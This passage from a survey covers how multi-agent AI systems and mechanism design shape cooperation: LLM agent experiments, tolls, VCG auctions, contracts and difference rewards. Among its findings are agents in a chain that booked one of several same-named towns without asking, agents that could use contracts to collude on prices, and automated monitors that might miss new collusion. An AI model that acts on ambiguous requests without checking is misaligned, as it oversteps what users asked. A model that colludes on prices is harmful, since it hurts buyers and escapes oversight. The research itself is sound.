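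The model also mattered when Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had groups of twelve agents play a game about giving. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. The rules were the same for every group, so the differences came from the models and from chance.

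The rules can matter just as much when the model stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a town whose name several places share. In the few runs of each version, the model on its own always asked what the user meant. When the same model ran as a chain of agents, with one interpreting the request and others carrying it out, the agents never asked. They picked one of the places and made the booking. The chain gave each agent a job to finish, but it did not make any of them less able to notice the ambiguity.

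Another of their experiments changed only one agent's prompt. Three agents with conflicting social norms had to agree on a plan, while a fourth summarised the discussion. When the fourth agent only summarised, two of three groups did not come close to agreement in ten rounds. When it also proposed compromises, all three groups soon came close. Here the designer could get a much better result without changing the model or the other agents' goals.

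Chance is the hardest of the three to assess, because long simulations are expensive and researchers often run only a few. Outcomes in Vallinder and Hughes's game also varied between runs of the same model. Flint and colleagues found that chance can decide the outcome completely in a small group and have no effect in a large one. With one run per model, researchers can't distinguish a difference between models from a difference between runs, unless the gap is very large or other runs have confirmed it.

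The evidence doesn't allow a general ranking of the three, because the effect of each depends on the others. A Grok agent was much more violent among other Grok agents than in a mixed town, and a model's slight preference for a word matters more in a large group than in a small one. To measure these interactions, researchers would have to vary the models and the rules together and run each combination many times.

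### From simulations to deployed agents

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and the newer Emergence World used cheaper models than the best available at the time. If newer models are better at acting on stated payoffs, as the warehouse experiment suggests, groups of them may behave more like the selfish players of game theory. They may also be better at proposing and keeping agreements. So results from one generation of models do not reliably predict how often the next will collude or cooperate.

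The objection that language models have no interests is strongest when researchers use them to stand in for people. Downes and colleagues think such simulations can be useful for studying how opinions or conventions spread, but not for studying bargaining or punishment. A company that wants to predict how its own agents will behave is less affected by this objection, because it can run the simulation with the model it plans to deploy, which doesn't need to resemble a person. The simulation's instructions, tools and incentives still need to resemble the real ones.

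Language-model agents in real use often lack the explicit payoffs that experiments give them. In the naming game, the prompt stated the number of points for every result, and Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to end with as many units as possible. Anagnou and Salge point out that a real purchasing agent may be told only to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a numerical value, and how the agent balances them depends on its training, so an experiment with explicit payoffs may not predict what it will do.

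Models may also recognise a famous game. In a simulation of Arthur's bar problem with GPT-4o agents, the prompt didn't say that the agents wanted to go to the bar, yet some of them left it for the good of the group. This could reflect a tendency to cooperate, or the model may have recognised the problem from its training data. Replacing the name "El Farol Bar" with "Bar" made no difference, but the model could still have recognised the problem's structure.

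A simulation's software can produce patterns that look like social behaviour. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, at least 94 per cent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. An observer who saw only the lack of conversation might have called the agents unsociable. The agents did, however, keep sending invitations after receiving the same clear error message thousands of times, a weakness that could matter elsewhere.

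Project Deal, Moltbook and AI Village (a long-running public experiment described in a later section) are closer to real use. But researchers have less control over such settings, so it is harder to tell what caused an outcome. Anagnou and Salge suggest a way to combine the realism of these settings with the control of an experiment. Researchers could use a deployed system's logs to reconstruct its state at some moment, then run it again with one thing changed, such as preventing agents from rewarding or punishing each other. If the pattern disappears, it depended on those rewards and punishments.

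## Changing the rules and payments

A company that opens a marketplace to other people's agents can't retrain them and often can't find out their goals. It can decide what they may do, what they see and what they pay. Mechanism design is the study of such decisions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes it as game theory in reverse, because the designer starts from an outcome and looks for a game that leads to it.

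### Tolls

In Pigou's network, selfish drivers all take the narrow road, although an even split would be best. Suppose the authority charges a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time. If every driver values an hour at $20, the toll is $10.

The toll is equivalent to half an hour of travel, so the narrow road now amounts to x + 1/2 hours for each driver when a fraction x of drivers use it, while the wide road still takes 1 hour. Drivers prefer the narrow road when x is below 1/2 and the wide road when x is above it, so traffic settles at x = 1/2. The average journey falls from 1 hour to 3/4 of an hour, the lowest possible, without anyone telling drivers which road to take. The toll works because it equals the delay that one more driver causes the others at the best split.

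The same reasoning gives a fee for the nine herders who overgraze their pasture. At the best total of 45 animals, one more animal costs the other herders 40 between them. With a fee of 40 per animal, a herder who adds a sixth animal gains 39 but pays another 40, so all nine keep five each.

A toll or fee doesn't by itself make the people who pay it better off. Drivers on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus a toll worth half an hour. The authority collects the whole gain. The herders are worse off than before. Each earned 81 with nine animals, and now earns 225 with five but pays 200 in fees, which leaves 25. If the authority returns a fixed 200 to each herder, each keeps 225. The refund has to be fixed because one that grew with the number of animals would cancel part of the fee.

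To set the toll exactly, the authority must know how delays rise with traffic and what drivers' time is worth. In this example, though, an inexact toll can still achieve much of the possible improvement. A toll of t hours leads to x = 1 − t and an average journey of 1 − t + t² hours. Tolls of 1/4 and 3/4 both give an average of 13/16 of an hour, which achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. The authority could therefore start with a guess and adjust it after watching the traffic.

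### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

Watching the traffic isn't enough when the best outcome depends on facts that only the agents know. For example, the manager of the ten meeting rooms needs to know which meetings are urgent. In Novikov's general definition, a mechanism consists of a set of possible messages for each agent and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome, including any payments. In a direct mechanism, each agent's message is a report of its type, meaning its private information.

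A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by lying about its type. In symbols, let F be the rule, θᵢ agent i's true type, θᵢ′ any other type it might report, and θ₋ᵢ the types of the others. Then

uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

If this holds for every combination of the others' types, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, requiring only that honesty be best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others report honestly.

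Many real mechanisms don't rely on honest reports. Suppose two agents bid for one item, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. Now suppose the auctioneer asks for their values and enters half of each reported value as that agent's bid. Lying to this auctioneer has the same effect as bidding something other than half one's value in the original auction, which wouldn't increase the agent's expected gain. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it leads to the same winner and price.

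The revelation principle extends this argument to every mechanism. The slides for Duke University's *Mechanism design* state that any outcomes a mechanism produces under strategic behaviour can also come from an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. A designer can therefore search only these mechanisms and then "translate back" the best one into a more realistic form, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains. If none of them achieves a goal, no other mechanism does.

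The principle is mainly a tool for analysis. The new mechanism may have other equilibria besides the honest one, and agents have to trust the auctioneer with everything they know. For example, if an agent reveals the most it would pay, the auctioneer may use that figure against it in the next negotiation.

### A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known way to make honesty a dominant strategy. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, agents report how much they value each outcome, the designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others.

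Suppose three agents each want one of two identical computing slots. They value a slot at 10, 7 and 4. The first two win, for a total value of 17.

| Agent's value | Others' total if it were absent | Others' total now | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner pays 4 because its slot would otherwise go to the agent that values one at 4. A winner's own bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. The agent with value 7 pays 4 for any bid above 4. If it bids less than 4, it loses the slot and its net gain of 3. The agent with value 4 could win by bidding more than 7, but it would then pay 7, the value of the agent it displaced, and end up 3 worse off.

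Endriss (2008), in *Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof that an agent in any VCG mechanism can't do better than to report its value honestly. The agent's net gain is its own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus what the others could have had without the agent. The agent can't influence the last term, so it wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two. The auctioneer maximises the sum of all reported values. If the agent reports honestly, the two sums are the same, so the auctioneer chooses the outcome the agent wants.

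The proof still works if the designer adds to an agent's payment any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute describe the usual choice, the Clarke pivot rule, under which the agents in an auction like this one never receive money and never lose by taking part.

A large advantage over a toll is that the designer doesn't need to know the agents' values in advance. But the proof assumes that each agent's utility is its value minus its payment, so a unit of money has to matter equally whether the agent is rich or poor. Each agent must also know what a slot is worth to it without learning what the others know. Finally, the auctioneer has to find the best allocation exactly, which can be too hard to compute when agents want different combinations of many items. If the auctioneer uses an approximation, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

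### Impossibility theorems

**Gibbard–Satterthwaite.** Honesty is much harder to achieve without payments. Suppose seven agents vote on plans A, B and C, and ties go to A. Three prefer A, three prefer B, and the last prefers C, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie, so A wins. The last agent can get a result it prefers by voting for B, which then wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that other voting rules have the same problem. Their theorem applies to any rule that chooses one outcome from the agents' rankings, without using payments or chance, if at least three outcomes can win and agents may have any ranking. Under such a rule, either some agent can sometimes gain by lying about its ranking, or one agent is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible outcomes always wins.

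A designer can avoid this problem by dropping any one of the conditions. Endriss identifies money as the crucial difference between voting and VCG. Agents also cannot gain by lying in a majority vote between two plans, or in a lottery that picks one agent at random and follows its ranking. Restricting the possible preferences can work too. Suppose five agents are choosing a room temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from the agent's ideal. Their ideals are 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25 degrees, and the rule picks the middle report, 21. The agent that wants 25 changes nothing by reporting 30, and if it reports less than 21, it makes the room colder.

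**Myerson–Satterthwaite.** Payments don't remove every obstacle. Consider one seller with an item and one possible buyer, where each knows only its own value. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can always meet all four of these demands:

- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- The seller receives what the buyer pays, with no outside money.
- Honesty is best on average, in the Bayesian sense.
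- Both expect to gain, or at least not lose, by taking part.

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap. If the buyer's value is certain to be higher than the seller's, a fixed price between the ranges meets all four demands.

VCG fails on the second demand. If the seller values the item at 4 and the buyer values it at 7, the buyer pays the seller's valuation, 4, and the seller receives the buyer's valuation, 7. Somebody else has to provide the missing 3. In general, the subsidy equals the gain from the trade.

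A designer who can't provide a subsidy may give up some trades instead. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a fixed price of 50 captures three quarters of the possible gains. The best mechanism that meets the other three demands captures 84 per cent, by letting the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. A designer could instead make participation compulsory. Ghoroghi applies the theorem to improving the energy efficiency of buildings, where the owner may pay for the work while the tenant saves on heating. He treats public subsidy as part of the mechanism. In his view, the question is which property to relax and what would be lost by doing so.

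**Budget balance.** The auction of computing slots has the opposite problem, a surplus of 8. This is fine if the auctioneer owns the slots, but not if the agents own them jointly and want to keep the money. If they divide it equally, each gets 8/3, and the agent with value 4 has a reason to overstate its value. If it bids 6.9, it still loses, but the price rises to 6.9 per slot and its share rises to 4.6.

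When agents may have any values, no mechanism can always pick the best allocation, make honesty a dominant strategy and balance its budget in every case. The designer can still return part of the money if each agent's refund depends only on the others' bids. If a fourth agent with value 3 joins the auction, the winners still pay 4 each. The designer can then refund each agent a quarter of the revenue that the other three would have produced without it. The first three agents get 1.5 each and the new one gets 2, so 6.5 of the 8 goes back. A designer who settles for Bayesian honesty, and knows how likely each value is, can balance the budget fully, but some agents may then prefer to stay out.

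**Collusion.** VCG protects against an agent lying alone, but not against several agents lying together. If the agent with value 4 agrees to bid nothing, the two winners pay nothing for their slots. They save 8 between them and can pay that agent for its help. Only the auctioneer loses money, because the slots still go to the agents that value them most.

In other cases, collusion also changes who wins. Suppose one agent has a job that needs both slots and is worth 10, while two others want one slot each and value it at 3. The large job should win, but if the two small agents each bid 10, they win with a total of 20. Each also pays nothing, because the others' total reported value is 10 whether or not it takes part. The total true value falls from 10 to 6. A single owner can do the same by entering one program under two names.

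A fixed price per slot removes the reason for such bids, because no bid affects the price. At a price of 4, the large job buys both slots for 8 and the small agents buy none. But at a price of 6 nobody buys, so a fixed price doesn't guarantee the best allocation as VCG does, and the designer again needs to know roughly what the slots are worth. Checking identities stops an owner from using several names, though it doesn't stop separate owners from colluding.

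### Contracts between agents

Agents can also change each other's payoffs without a designer, by making binding promises. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each agent makes a binding promise to pay the other p for cooperating.

If the column player cooperates, the row player pays p either way. It gets 3 by cooperating, because the two payments cancel, and 5 − p by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is more than 2. If the column player defects, the row player gets p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is more than 1. Any p above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, and the same is true for the column player. The table shows the payoffs when p is 2.5.

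| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) explains why agents would offer such payments even if they don't care about each other. A player will pay up to what it would lose if the other defected, and the other will accept any payment that covers what it would gain by defecting. Starting from mutual cooperation, the loss here is 3 and the gain is 2, so both would agree to a payment between 2 and 3.

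If each agent can promise any payment without the other's consent, the good contract may not hold. Suppose the column player has promised to pay the row player 2.5 for cooperating. The row player could now promise to pay the column player 10 if the row player itself cooperates, and 1.1 if the column player cooperates while the row player defects. The first promise ensures that the row player will defect. The column player then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The row player ends up with 3.9 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

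Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analysed promises of this kind in 2005. As *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) notes, they showed that payments chosen by the players need not lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes the cause as another prisoner's dilemma, in which each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

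Their remedy is to let players promise only small amounts in each of several rounds, and to continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, two players get nothing in the only equilibrium. Another outcome would give the first player 10 and the second -3. The first player promises to pay the second 1 unit if that outcome occurs, then adds 1 unit each round until the promises total 6. After that payment, the outcome would give the players 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, they stop making promises and play the original equilibrium, which no single round of promises is large enough to change.

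Geffner and colleagues proved that, except in certain degenerate games, this procedure can support any outcome that has the highest possible total payoff and is better for every player than the original equilibrium. They acknowledge that the agents might not find such an agreement on their own and may disagree over who gets the larger share. Contracts also require someone to observe what the agents did and collect the money. No contract can cover every contingency, a problem discussed in the next section.

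### Repetition, reputation and mediators

Three other arrangements can make cooperation rational without transferring money. The simplest is to repeat the game with the same partner. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and both agents cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). One that defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 1/2 or more.

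Reputation extends this threat to agents that change partners, since a new partner can look up what an agent did before. But if the record lists only defections, an agent that defects to punish a cheat looks the same as one that cheats, so punishing could damage the punisher's reputation. One solution is to count a defection as bad only if the partner was in good standing, which requires knowing the partner's record and the records of the partner's earlier partners.

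A mediator is a third party that can act for agents who delegate their decisions to it, following a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting. It raises a player's payoff from 1 to 3 if the other player also delegates, and otherwise gives the same payoff as defecting, because the mediator defects. Navigation apps could similarly choose routes jointly for all drivers who leave the choice to them.

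### CoopEval's comparison

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested all four arrangements on language-model agents, which they told to maximise their own points. They used four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
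- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each therefore wants to go just below the other, down to 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed each round. Altogether the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

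Without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, usually in every trial, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it kept its money in about 80 per cent of public goods decisions. In the table below, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
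|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, own record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

The mechanisms differ much more in practice than in theory. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts and mediators can make any outcome an equilibrium if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation with partners' records can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. But always defecting is also an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, so agents still have to find the better one.

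Agents cooperated most readily when they had little to work out. In the contract and mediator games, each agent proposed a contract or a mediator and the group voted on which to use, so one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts that models proposed made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others did. With reputation, agents had to interpret a partner's history, and they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra records became clutter, and that reputation might have worked better if the agents had been able to agree on a norm for interpreting them. The ranking therefore applies only to the versions of the mechanisms tested, not to reputation or contracts in general.

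An agent may also fail to act on an incentive it understands. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Designers who rely on a proof that honesty or cooperation is a dominant strategy are assuming that agents will use that strategy, so they should test this on the models that will take part.

Tewolde and colleagues next simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell from 7 to 2. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to 99 or more because models that played these games badly lost users. It is encouraging that competition favoured cooperation under these mechanisms. But the simulation included only six existing models, none built to exploit the others. Agents designed or trained to beat a particular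 mechanism would be a harder test.

High averages can also hide an unequal division. When the models had contracts in the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1.04 it earned with no mechanism, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's earnings varied so much between runs that a few bad contracts could explain the lower average. Still, the result shows that a contract can raise the total and leave one party worse off. If G includes a minimum for each agent, the designer may have to limit what contracts can transfer.

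The scores also leave out everyone who isn't a player. CoopEval describes the traveller's dilemma as two sellers setting prices, so its "cooperative" outcome is a high price for both, as in the price cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. A platform that offers its agents enforceable contracts therefore needs to decide which contracts it won't enforce.

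### Proposals for markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how to design whole markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of people. They expect such markets to develop by default as companies deploy agents, and to have high "permeability", the degree to which they are linked to the ordinary economy. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused a "flash crash" in share prices in 2010, and a similar crash in a highly permeable agent economy could spread to people's jobs and savings. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose building some agent markets deliberately, with controlled links to the ordinary economy.

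One of their main ideas is an auction with equal budgets, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair shares. In an ordinary auction, a rich user's agent can outbid a poor user's agent even if the poor user needs the item more. Here, every user would get the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority. The aim is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. This is plausible if everyone faces the same prices, because each user could then have bought what any other user bought.

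But a special currency creates a problem for honest bidding. If credits are worth nothing outside a single auction, every agent should bid its whole budget, however little its user cares about the item. The bids are then no guide to how much each user values the item, and VCG's proof doesn't apply, because the agent loses nothing of value when it spends credits. Credits work better if agents can save them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, receives credits in return, and spends them later on something its user cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues note that early studies of such auctions had good results, provided the agents could evaluate the future consequences of giving way.

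Equal budgets don't make agents equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that better agents may bid more skilfully or get more out of what they buy, and that people without agents would need some other protection. The unequal results in Anthropic's Project Deal are a reason to take this concern seriously.

Their paper also proposes "mission economies", in which a market rewards agents for progress towards a public goal, such as reducing pollution. This amounts to paying agents according to a chosen G. It is hard to state the goal well enough to stop agents from collecting the reward without doing the work, or from damaging one goal while advancing another. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where governments have tried or planned them.

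Several of their technical proposals address weaknesses of the mechanisms described above. To make reputation easier to check, a marketplace could give an agent a signed digital certificate of its past transactions, which buyers would accept only if they trusted that marketplace. To stop one owner from bidding or claiming benefits under many names, the system could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Cryptography could let an agent prove during a negotiation that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget to the other side.

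Trades would happen too fast for people to approve each one, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity, a second automated system could freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The monitors could make mistakes or miss a new kind of collusion, so their performance would need testing.

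*Virtual Agent Economies* contains no experiments, and its designs have many parts that could interact in unexpected ways. It recommends that supervised trials come before any wider use, with narrow goals such as managing a university campus's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. In these trials, the organisers could compare the market's results with a stated G and change the rules while the possible damage was still small.

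## Changing what the agents want

A company that runs its own programs can decide what each one tries to achieve, so it doesn't have to steer them with tolls or auctions. Wolpert and Tumer call their method for choosing these goals "collective intelligence". Each agent is a program that gradually learns how to raise whatever private utility it is given, and Wolpert and Tumer hope that well-chosen utilities will leave little to tune by hand.

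Giving every agent G itself as its private utility works for a few agents but badly for hundreds, because a good private utility needs two properties that conflict.

### Factoredness and learnability

Private utilities are factored if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs fixed, its own utility rises exactly when G rises. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are not factored if G is their sum, since a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 while G falls from 6 to 5. If both players have G as their private utility, the system is factored by definition. Even when utilities are factored, a change that benefits one agent can lower another's utility by any amount, as long as G rises.

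Learnability measures how easily an agent can detect the effect of its own actions. It is a ratio:

learnability = (average change in the agent's utility when only that agent acts differently) ÷ (average change when only the others act differently).

Suppose a hundred programs each sell a different product, and G is total sales. If every program's utility is G, a program that finds a better sales pitch may still have lower utility that week because some of the other 99 sold less. The program could take many weeks to discover that the pitch works. If its utility is its own sales, it will find out much sooner.

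Own sales are factored in this example only because the products don't compete. In general, utilities can't be both factored and perfectly learnable, since perfect learnability means that an agent's utility depends only on its own action. In the earlier example with two programs, each chooses one of two identical links, and G is highest if they choose different ones. A utility that depends only on the first program's choice ranks the links the same way whatever the second program does. But which link is better for G depends on the second program's choice, so this utility sometimes ranks them wrongly.

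### The wonderful life utility

Wolpert and Tumer's compromise is the wonderful life utility, named after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what the world would have been like without him. If z stands for everything the agents do, agent i's utility is

WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i removed).

This utility is factored because agent i's action doesn't affect the second term, so changing the action changes the agent's utility by exactly as much as it changes G. The same is true of any utility of the form G minus a term the agent can't affect. Researchers now usually call these utilities difference rewards.

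The second term doesn't change what the agent should do, but it usually makes the right action easier to learn. Anything the agent doesn't affect is the same in both terms and cancels out. For the hundred sales programs, the other 99 programs' sales cancel, so each program's utility is its own sales. If the products competed, a program that sold 10 units, 4 of them to customers who would otherwise have bought from the others, would have a utility of 6. The second term doesn't help when only two programs are choosing links. Removing one always leaves the other alone on a link, so the term is constant and removes no noise.

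Like the wonderful life utility, a truthful participant's net gain in a VCG auction is the total value with it minus the total without it. In the auction of computing slots, the agent with value 10 gained 6, because the total was 17 with it and 11 without it. VCG gives the absent agent's slot to someone else before calculating the second total, whereas the wonderful life utility leaves the others' actions unchanged. The utility can also replace a toll. In Pigou's network, it would make routing programs count the delay they cause others, so they would divide evenly between the roads without paying.

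Since each agent's utility changes by the same amount as G, the agents are playing a potential game whose potential is G. G therefore rises as agents improve their own utilities one at a time, but they may stop far from the best arrangement. In the earlier example of ten users on a line that costs 10, one user who moved alone to the line that costs 1 would raise the total cost to 11. Every user would therefore stay, whether its utility were the wonderful life utility or G itself, although the ten would save 9 in total by moving together.

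Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe the aristocrat utility, a variant that is even easier to learn from. It subtracts the average value of G over the actions the agent might have taken, with the others' actions fixed, instead of removing the agent. They tested it on 100 faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. One agent per device decided whether to include it, with the aim of making the included devices' errors cancel out. After 200 rounds, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search program, and agents with G did poorly. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat agents' remaining error was about a twentieth of the search program's. The drawback is having to estimate G for every action an agent could have taken.

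### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert and Tumer tested the wonderful life utility on a version of Arthur's bar problem in which 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with y guests is worth y · exp(−y/6), which is highest with six guests, and G is the total over all nights and weeks. They tested one case where all seven nights counted equally and another where only one night did.

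Each agent estimated how rewarding each night was, updated its estimates after each visit, and tended to choose nights with high estimates. Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards. The first divided each night's value equally among its guests. The second gave every agent the week's total value. The third, the wonderful life reward, gave each agent the value of the night it attended minus what that value would have been with one guest fewer.

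| Guests | Night's value | Equal share | Wonderful life reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 12 | 1.624 | 0.135 | −0.135 |

The twelfth guest reduces the night's value from 1.759 to 1.624. Under equal shares, that guest still receives +0.135 and has no reason to regret coming. Under the wonderful life reward, the guest receives −0.135, which is the change in the night's value caused by coming. The best attendance is six, so the wonderful life reward turns negative with the seventh guest, while an equal share is always positive.

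With equal shares, results were very poor and got worse as the agents learned. When only one night counted, every agent had an incentive to go that night, and the crowding destroyed the value they were sharing. The equal shares add up exactly to the night's total value, so a designer can't assume that private utilities that sum to G are factored.

Agents with either of the other two rewards eventually reached the best possible result, but those with the global reward took much longer. Averaged over 50 runs, they took 1,250 weeks when one night counted, about 5 times as long as agents with the wonderful life reward, and 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted, more than 30 times as long. The global reward also worked less well as the number of agents grew. The wonderful life reward needs less information, because an agent only has to know how many guests came on its own night.

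With seven equal nights, the best result puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which may look odd to anyone who thinks of the agents as people. Those 132 have a miserable evening, but G loses only one night's value. The agents have no reason to avoid the crowded night for their own sake, because their utilities measure only their effect on G. A designer who wants each agent to have a tolerable evening has to include that in G.

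Wolpert and Tumer also simulated routers sending data through a network. They compared routers using an approximate wonderful life utility with routers that always knew the fastest path for their own data. The first group delivered more data overall, despite having worse information, and avoided Braess's paradox in the networks designed to produce it.

### Wrong guesses about who affects whom

In the bar, removing an agent means subtracting one guest. The calculation is harder if an agent's action changes what others do, because the designer must remove those changes too. A designer who doesn't know whom an agent influences must guess, and a wrong guess can make the utility worse than useless.

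Wolpert and Tumer built an experiment to produce this failure. Each leader had two followers, who always attended on the leader's night regardless of their own choice. G depended on which nights the three attended. Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, and a group adds 1 to G if it attends on night 1 and nothing if it attends on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1.

If the designer knows about the followers, the calculation resets all three agents to night 0. The leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 1. If the designer overlooks the followers, the calculation resets only the leader and compares the real outcome with an impossible one, in which the leader attends on night 0 and the followers on night 1. If G's formula gives that combination a value of 3, the leader gets 1 − 3 = −2 for choosing night 1, so it learns to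 choose night 0, the worse option.

With values chosen to cause the greatest damage, results started badly and declined. After 500 weeks, a separate program began looking for agents that tended to attend on the same nights. It treated each agent as influencing the two others whose attendance most closely matched its own, and recalculated the utilities. Performance jumped to the best possible level. In another set of runs, with random values, the program made the correction after 2,000 weeks, which caused a brief decline before the system reached the optimum.

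This is an easy case for such a program, because the followers copied their leaders perfectly. In other cases, correlation is a less reliable sign of influence. For example, two delivery programs may both avoid a road because of the same roadworks, even if neither affects the other. The correction also requires someone who can observe all the agents, though no one has to control their choices.

### Difference rewards in later research

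Both ideas are still used in research on credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained cooperating agents with a "counterfactual baseline", which subtracts the average expected result over the actions an agent could have taken. This closely resembles the aristocrat utility. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) lists their work among the forerunners of current methods for training language-model agents.

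*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the wonderful life idea to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems together. A shared reward can encourage one model to leave the work to the other, so the method compares the pair's result with the result without one of them. This often improved performance, but the gains varied between models and problem sets.

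Removing an agent is harder here than in the bar, where the designer has a formula for G. To find out what a group of language models would have done without one member, researchers usually have to run part of the task again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that when a method does this for single messages, the computation required grows with the number of messages and the length of the exchange. The comparison can also mislead. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several models each describe one region of a medical image and another combines their descriptions. Removing one description gives the combining model an unfamiliar input, so the change in the report partly reflects how well that model handles the gap. Few researchers have worked on these problems. *From Reasoning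 to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts only four main methods for groups of agents among more than fifty.

### Agents that care about others' payoffs

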